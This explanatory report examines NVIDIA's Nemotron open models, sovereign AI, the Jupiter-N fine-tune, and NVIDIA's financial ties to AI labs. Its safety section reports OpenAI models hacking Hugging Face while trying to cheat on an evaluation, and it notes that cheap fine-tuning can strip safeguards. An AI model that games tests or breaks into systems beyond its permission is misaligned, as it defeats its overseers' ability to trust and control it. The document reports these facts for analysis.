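Amodei agrees with the signatories that open models widen access and give customers more control, and that targeted legal measures are the right answer to distillation. Of his demands, the one about chips conflicts most directly with NVIDIA's business, although little of that business was left in China by then. Kress said on NVIDIA's August earnings call that H200 sales to customers based in China, under US licences, had brought in less than 1% of data centre revenue that quarter.

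Every side in this dispute had something to gain. Forlini doubts the high-minded language on every side, and notes that open models could become NVIDIA's main source of chip sales if the closed labs move to their own chips. The closed labs benefit from scrutiny of cheaper rivals, and critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, describe this as possible regulatory capture.

### Do open models spread innovation?

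Huang's least disputed claim is that open models help startups and universities, which can build on a downloaded model without paying for pretraining. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Michele Catasta of Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could push down prices.

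The main difficulty is paying for the next advance. If open developers train their models partly on the outputs of closed models and then give away something similar, they take customers from the companies whose research they depend on. Innovation could spread faster for a few years, then slow as those companies lose the revenue that funds their research.

Huang replies that free models enlarge the market, because people try AI at no charge and many later pay for a closed service that is more convenient, reliable or capable. Axios reported in late July that Anthropic's business customers were still paying premium prices, which supports his argument, but Kimi K3 was only two weeks old at the time. His argument also depends on the closed labs staying ahead, because customers have less reason to pay once a free model is just as good.

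### Do they let countries own their AI?

Jupiter-N is a useful test because its developer set out to make a sovereign model and published all the training data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how the British company Locai Labs adapted Nemotron 3 Super, the middle-sized model in NVIDIA's third Nemotron generation. Locai wanted to improve the model's Welsh, its fit with British customs, and its use of the command line. Welsh is not among the seven languages Super officially supports.

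#### How Locai made Jupiter-N

Locai used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them. The final run took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs, or 74 GPU-hours. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models from scratch, which Drayson says took 39.3 million GPU-hours. The 74 GPU-hours exclude Locai's earlier experiments and all the computing NVIDIA had already put into Super, but they show why Huang could recommend this route to small countries.

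From NVIDIA's published command-line examples, Locai selected the ones that Super found least familiar. It had Super continue each of 226,000 examples for 32 tokens and measured the entropy at each step:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of the 20 most likely next tokens, rescaled so the 20 probabilities sum to 1. H ranges from 0, when one token has probability 1, to about 3, when all 20 are equally likely. Locai averaged H over the 32 steps and kept the 30,000 examples with the highest averages.

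Training on new material can make a model forget what it knew. To prevent this, Locai mixed in some of NVIDIA's original post-training data and new answers generated by Super. Locai could reuse the original data only because NVIDIA publishes its data as well as its weights.

The table groups Locai's nine datasets by where the text came from.

| Source of the training text | Million tokens | Share |
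|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's published datasets (command-line sessions and chats) | 647.9 | 91.0% |
| NVIDIA's chats, translated into Welsh by Qwen | 35.9 | 5.0% |
| Answers written by Nemotron 3 Super | 16.8 | 2.4% |
| Welsh parliamentary records and legislation | 9.8 | 1.4% |
| Advice on British customs, written by Qwen | 1.4 | 0.2% |

Only 1.4% of the tokens came from British institutions. Token counts overstate NVIDIA's share because command-line sessions are very long. The Welsh parliamentary and legal texts make up 32% of the examples. Nearly everything else, including the answers meant to teach British manners, came from NVIDIA or a Chinese model.

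#### What it gained

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh ARC-Easy (50 science questions) | 54.0% | 72.0% | 9 |
| Welsh MMLU-Lite (400 knowledge questions) | 56.0% | 61.25% | 21 |
| Terminal Bench 2 (55 command-line tasks) | 43.6% | 52.7% | 5 |
| GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems) | 93.56% | 94.01% | 6 |

The Welsh results are encouraging, but the tests are small, and a gain of five tasks out of 55 could easily be luck. The Welsh tests are also adapted from English ones and check facts more than fluency. All the professionally translated Welsh in the training data came from parliamentary and legal texts, so Drayson warns that the model may do worse at informal Welsh. Nobody has yet used human judges to check whether its answers suit British culture better. The maths result suggests that the new training did little damage to what Super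 could already do.

Britain therefore gained a model that a local company can inspect, alter and run without permission, but not the ability to make one. If NVIDIA stopped publishing models, Locai could keep improving Jupiter-N but would need another company's model for the next generation.

#### Hardware and export rules

A country that owns its model still needs chips, and the chips are usually NVIDIA's. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a StorageNewsletter opinion piece named after the letter, complains that Europeans too often reduce sovereignty to keeping data in local buildings with local electricity, while they import nearly all the hardware. The US government decides which countries may buy the most advanced chips. It requires NVIDIA to get licences for its sales to China, and the company has left Chinese data centres out of its revenue forecasts.

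The best reply is that a closed model adds a second dependency to the existing one on American chips. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Washington has no comparable way to shut down a copy of Nemotron already on a British server, and the server's chips would keep working too. Open weights therefore protect what a country already runs, but they do little to help it expand, because it would have to buy more chips, and AMD, the obvious alternative supplier, is also American.

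#### What sovereign AI is worth to NVIDIA

NVIDIA's sovereign AI revenue exceeded $30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, more than triple the previous year's figure, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Durable AI Infrastructure Demand*. The main contributors were the UK, France, the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore. NVIDIA reported total revenue of $215.9 billion that year, so sovereign AI made up about 14%.

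NVIDIA's sovereign AI business has since grown faster than the rest of the company. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that sovereign AI revenue for the quarter to July rose 35% from the previous quarter and more than tripled in a year, while total data centre revenue rose 18% from the previous quarter. She gave no dollar figure for sovereign AI. Most of the sales went through regional "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips.

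Kress also explained that such customers are attractive because many buyers beyond the largest cloud companies have "no interest in designing their own custom silicon". She called NVIDIA a "neutral partner" to every country and neocloud. But NVIDIA now guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income and takes a share of what they earn above it, so it has a stake in how well those neoclouds do.

Huang's advice may still be right, but he was recommending a national purchase that NVIDIA would profit from whichever model the country ran on the chips. NVIDIA doesn't disclose how much of the revenue from such purchases, if any, depends on Nemotron.

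### Do they make AI safer?

The letter's signatories argue that many outside researchers can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They add that relying on only a few closed models creates single points of failure. Huang made the last point to Axios and also called on Anthropic to offer Mythos to "everyone", though Anthropic restricts the model because of its cyber abilities. He rejected the fear that downloaded Chinese models give Beijing a "backdoor", arguing that a company can run them in a sealed environment and control what they can access.

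The signatories concede the central problem that a developer can't recall weights once it has released them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. A closed provider can watch for misuse, block an account or correct a fault for everyone at once, whereas users of an open model can train its safeguards away. Jupiter-N, a harmless project, shows how little computing it takes to change a large model's behaviour. Drayson also cites earlier research in which ordinary further training accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

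Someone misusing Nemotron 3 Super may hardly need to remove its safeguards. Drayson ran it on AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, that the UK's AI safety institute helped to develop. Super's harmful completion rate was 55.4% when it reasoned first and 78.6% when it didn't. Jupiter-N did slightly better, at 53.8% and 73.4%, though none of Locai's datasets was mainly about safety. These figures reflect Super's compliance with harmful requests more than the damage it could do, since it is much less capable than the best models. The same compliance in a much stronger Nemotron would be more serious.

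Closed models can fail too. Forlini recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed its models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the hack, but it meant OpenAI could still restrict the models afterwards.

Anthropic disputes the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Whether it does probably depends on the field. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often release a fix within days, so giving defenders good tools early is valuable. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Huang's argument about testing and rapid fixes mostly doesn't apply in that case.

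Neither side offers measurements of which effect is larger. Amodei proposes testing models before release, which matters most for open models because the developer can't recall them afterwards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that regulators should consider capability and risk, not just openness. It also warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation but don't say what should happen if a model fails.

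### After Huang's resignation

Jensen Huang argues that every country should produce its own AI. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, he said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history." Open models support this goal because governments and local companies can adapt them to their own languages and data and run them on domestic infrastructure. When NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, Huang called open innovation "the foundation of AI progress." Sovereign AI also benefits NVIDIA commercially, since countries that build their own systems need the kind of computing hardware it sells.

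The company's policy on open models has not visibly changed. Kress told analysts on 17 November that it was "business as usual" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*), and NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 Super two weeks later. Other executives also made the sovereignty argument before Huang left. In October, Briski told European customers that they could adapt NVIDIA's models with local data and run them "on infrastructure they control" (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*).

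Huang's willingness to argue with Washington may be harder to replace. Kress spent much of her first call as interim chief executive on financial figures. The board is still looking inside and outside the company for a permanent successor.

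## Supplier, investor and rival: NVIDIA and the AI labs that buy its chips

Nemotron competes with models made by some of NVIDIA's most important customers. Data centre products brought in $107.6 billion between August and October 2026, about 93% of NVIDIA's sales (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Much of that money comes from a few companies, several of which design their own chips or train their own models.

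### A few large buyers

NVIDIA splits its data centre revenue into two parts. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the rest comes from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies, other businesses and governments. The figures below come from NVIDIA's filing for the quarter to April, Fortune (2026) and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

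| Quarter | Hyperscale | Other data centre customers | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | $37.9 billion | $37.4 billion | 50% |
| May–July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| August–October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

NVIDIA's sales outside the hyperscale group nearly tripled in a year, and the company hopes open models will encourage this kind of growth. But since the spring the largest companies have increased their spending faster, so NVIDIA has become more dependent on them.

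NVIDIA's filings also disclose how much its biggest direct customers buy, without naming them. In the quarter to April, three of them accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue. For the first half of the fiscal year, the top three shares were 16%, 15% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Direct customers include manufacturers that build the chips into servers for others, so they aren't always the companies that use the chips.

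AI labs are especially hard to identify in these figures. A lab often rents its computing from a cloud company, so NVIDIA records a sale to the cloud company or its server manufacturer. NVIDIA estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue in this way. It doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in the same words.

NVIDIA also rents computing from cloud companies, and in its filing for the quarter to July, NVIDIA (2026) listed Nemotron among the projects it develops this way. A cloud company can therefore buy NVIDIA's chips, rent some of them to a lab, and rent others back to NVIDIA to train a model that competes with the lab's.

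### Investments and guarantees

NVIDIA spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. Its stakes in private companies had reached $47.9 billion by late July, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. In the first half of the fiscal year, NVIDIA recorded gains of $23.7 billion on its shareholdings. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov calls the company "double exposed". A slowdown in AI would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shareholdings.

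The sums NVIDIA has announced for individual labs are a poor guide to what it has paid. In September 2025 it pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the lab brought data centres into use, but in December Fortune (2025) reported that the companies still hadn't signed a final agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from NVIDIA, and in March Huang said NVIDIA was unlikely to invest the full $100 billion.

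NVIDIA agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. The lab would start with one gigawatt of NVIDIA computing, according to NVIDIA (2025). (Developers measure data centres by the electricity they use, and one gigawatt could power about 750,000 American homes.)

| Commitment | Largest sum announced | What NVIDIA has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in OpenAI | $100 billion, later $30 billion | Unclear |
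| Investment in Anthropic | $10 billion | Unclear |
| Guarantee for data centres leased to OpenAI | $105 billion | Nothing by 25 October 2026 |

NVIDIA's quarterly reports combine its private investments into one total, so they don't list these two separately. At the end of July, the company had promised another $25 billion to AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

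#### The Ohio guarantee

The $105 billion guarantee is for a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own it and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The campus could eventually hold 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, and NVIDIA's guarantee covers the first 4.25. OpenAI expects the first 0.8 gigawatts by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

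NVIDIA argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that frontier labs need such help because they are growing faster than their credit allows. A young lab with large losses can't sign a 20-year lease on its own reputation the way a large cloud company can.

Under the guarantee described in Dina (2026), *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, NVIDIA owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. If either happens, SB Energy must try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell the site. NVIDIA pays only the remaining shortfall. For example, if NVIDIA had guaranteed $10 billion for a building that SB Energy could sell for only $7 billion, NVIDIA would pay $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay anything NVIDIA pays out, though it could repay little if it were insolvent.

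Dina says the guarantee covers the value of the buildings but not OpenAI's rent. NVIDIA describes it more broadly, as supporting "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as the value of the site. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the data centres open between 2028 and 2030, and NVIDIA's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

In return, the first phase will use only NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA expects each generation of its systems there to bring in $150–200 billion. At its current gross margin of about 75%, the gross profit from the first generation alone would be more than NVIDIA could lose on the guarantee. But that profit depends on OpenAI staying solvent long enough to fill the buildings. NVIDIA says another tenant could take over because its chips can run almost any AI workload, but OpenAI would be most likely to fail in a general slump, when few other companies would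 want the space.

Reporters have asked whether this is circular financing, in which a supplier funds the purchase of its own products. NVIDIA had considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion, and Fortune (2026) links the smaller final figure to investors' worries about circular financing. NVIDIA's answer is that "OpenAI will pay the lease." That is the plan, and by 25 October NVIDIA had paid nothing on any of its guarantees, which could cost it at most $118 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). But the guarantee still helps OpenAI order more NVIDIA chips than it could have financed alone, so some of the demand for the chips depends on NVIDIA's credit.

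### How a free model could hurt a lab

A free model can cost a closed lab money even if it isn't as good as the best closed models. Suppose a company pays a closed lab $100,000 a month, including $60,000 for simple work such as sorting emails, and an open model could do that work for $15,000 in computing costs. If the company switches, the lab loses $60,000 a month in revenue. If the lab cuts its price to $15,000 to keep the work, it loses $45,000 and still has to run the requests. Either way, it has less money to train its next model, and that training costs the same however many customers it has.

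Nemotron is better suited to this simpler work than to the long, difficult tasks where closed models lead by a wide margin. Chinese open-weight models are more capable and put the same pressure on prices, so Nemotron's own effect on the labs is probably small so far.

Any serious damage to OpenAI would also hurt NVIDIA. OpenAI would buy fewer chips, NVIDIA's shares in it would lose value, and NVIDIA might have to pay out on the Ohio guarantee. When NVIDIA released the first Nemotron model in 2023, it mainly had chip sales at risk.

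### Custom chips and other suppliers

A lab that objected to its supplier's models could buy fewer of its chips. All the large labs and their cloud partners were already reducing their dependence on NVIDIA before Nemotron 3 existed:

- Google began using its own chips, called TPUs, in its data centres in 2015. It trains its Gemini models on them and rents them to other companies.
- Microsoft announced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023, the same month as the first Nemotron model.
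- OpenAI announced two deals in October 2025, one with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom chips and one with AMD for 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs.
- Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Google's. In October 2025 it announced a deal to use up to a million TPUs.

NVIDIA released the first Nemotron 3 model in December 2025, so none of these decisions can have been a response to it. Microsoft announced its next chip, Maia 200, in January 2026, but chips take years to design, and this one must have been nearly finished when Nemotron 3 came out. The labs and cloud companies also have a simpler motive, since a large buyer that designs its own chip can hope to avoid paying part of NVIDIA's profit margin.

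Moving away from NVIDIA is slow, however, because developers have to adapt their software to each new kind of chip and every supplier has limited manufacturing capacity. NVIDIA estimates OpenAI's existing and planned use of its systems at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, worth much of a possible $600 billion in sales if the Ohio arrangement expands. With the 10 gigawatts from Broadcom and 6 from AMD, NVIDIA would have about 43% of the capacity in the three plans. While diversifying, OpenAI is also signing a 20-year lease on buildings where it can use only NVIDIA's chips in the first phase.

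The large cloud companies are in a similar position. Google and Microsoft both design chips that compete with NVIDIA's, yet both were running its newest systems in the autumn, according to Blackwood.

NVIDIA gains most when open models win customers from labs that make little use of its chips, so a customer won from Gemini is worth more to it than one won from OpenAI. Anthropic falls in between because it uses chips from three suppliers.

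### The Nemotron Coalition

NVIDIA has recruited smaller developers to help with its models. On 16 March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition with eight founding members.

| Member | Main business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | French model developer | Developing the first base model with NVIDIA |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Models and tools for adapting them | Data |
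| Reflection AI | American open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Cursor | AI coding software | Performance requirements and test data |
| Perplexity | AI search | Expertise in model development |
| LangChain | Software for building AI agents | Tool use, long tasks and testing |
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Skills in handling images and other media |
| Sarvam | Indian model developer | Models for local languages and speech |

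Mistral and NVIDIA plan to train the base model on NVIDIA's cloud service, and the other members will help with post-training and evaluation. The model will then be the basis for the Nemotron 4 family. The announcement says only that members "may contribute" data, research and staff, and gives no figures for the computing or money that any of them will provide.

The members get a strong base model without paying the full cost of pretraining it, and they remain free to develop their own models. NVIDIA plans to release the weights to everyone, so the members' advantage over outsiders is their influence on how the model is developed. If Cursor supplies tests based on real programming work, for example, the engineers are more likely to improve the model at the tasks Cursor's customers need.

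Smaller companies can gain from the arrangement even if it hurts the largest labs, because many of these companies both buy and build models. Cursor and Perplexity have built products on closed models while competing with the labs' own coding and search tools. A good free model gives them a fallback if a lab raises its prices. Customers use Thinking Machines' Tinker service to adapt open models, so a better base model improves the service.

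Mistral and Reflection take a greater risk because they develop their own models, which could become harder to sell if a much richer company offers one for free. Joining the coalition at least gives them some control over that free model. NVIDIA had also invested in both companies before the coalition began, so they are not entirely independent partners.

### Partner, competitor or hedge?

NVIDIA presents Nemotron as an addition to closed models. Catanzaro told Interconnects that the company was excited about the leading labs' services too. NVIDIA has no mass-market chatbot to rival ChatGPT, and it has invested heavily in labs that sell one. But whatever its motives, NVIDIA can still take customers from labs such as OpenAI, even if it earns nothing from the model itself.

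For now NVIDIA competes with the labs mainly for cheaper tasks, and Nemotron would have to improve a great deal before it could replace the best closed models on difficult work. Wired, which reported the $26 billion plan for open models in March 2026, suggested that the spending could turn NVIDIA into a frontier lab able to compete with OpenAI. However, even if that disputed figure is right, NVIDIA spent more than twice as much on other companies' shares in nine months as it would spend on open models in five years.

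Forlini, who reported on the dispute over Chinese models, sees open models as a hedge against the labs moving to their own chips. This explanation fits the order of events better, since the labs' chip projects came first. It also fits NVIDIA's warning in its filings that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers run them on competitors' chips. Developers are less likely to do that with a model family that runs best in NVIDIA's own number format. But Nemotron can only be a partial hedge, because Google can also offer open models on its TPUs.

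Open models could also make closed labs buy more chips. When a free model catches up with last year's best closed one, the labs have to train something better to justify their prices. NVIDIA might therefore profit from both open and closed models, but only while the labs can still raise the money for training. At present, most of this pressure comes from Chinese models and would exist without Nemotron.

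Lambert argues that NVIDIA can afford to give models away because it benefits when researchers work on its chips. He told Catanzaro that something like NVIDIA is "the only company that has an obvious business model for open models". Lambert campaigns for more investment in American open models, so he has reason to welcome NVIDIA's support. "Only" is too strong, since Alibaba can profit when people run its free Qwen models on its cloud. Still, NVIDIA's ability to give models away could make it a difficult competitor for the labs.

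OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have commented publicly on Nemotron. Their statements about open models during the summer mostly concerned Chinese developers, distillation and safety. They may see no threat in a model that trails theirs by so much, or they may prefer not to quarrel with a company that supplies their chips and owns some of their shares.
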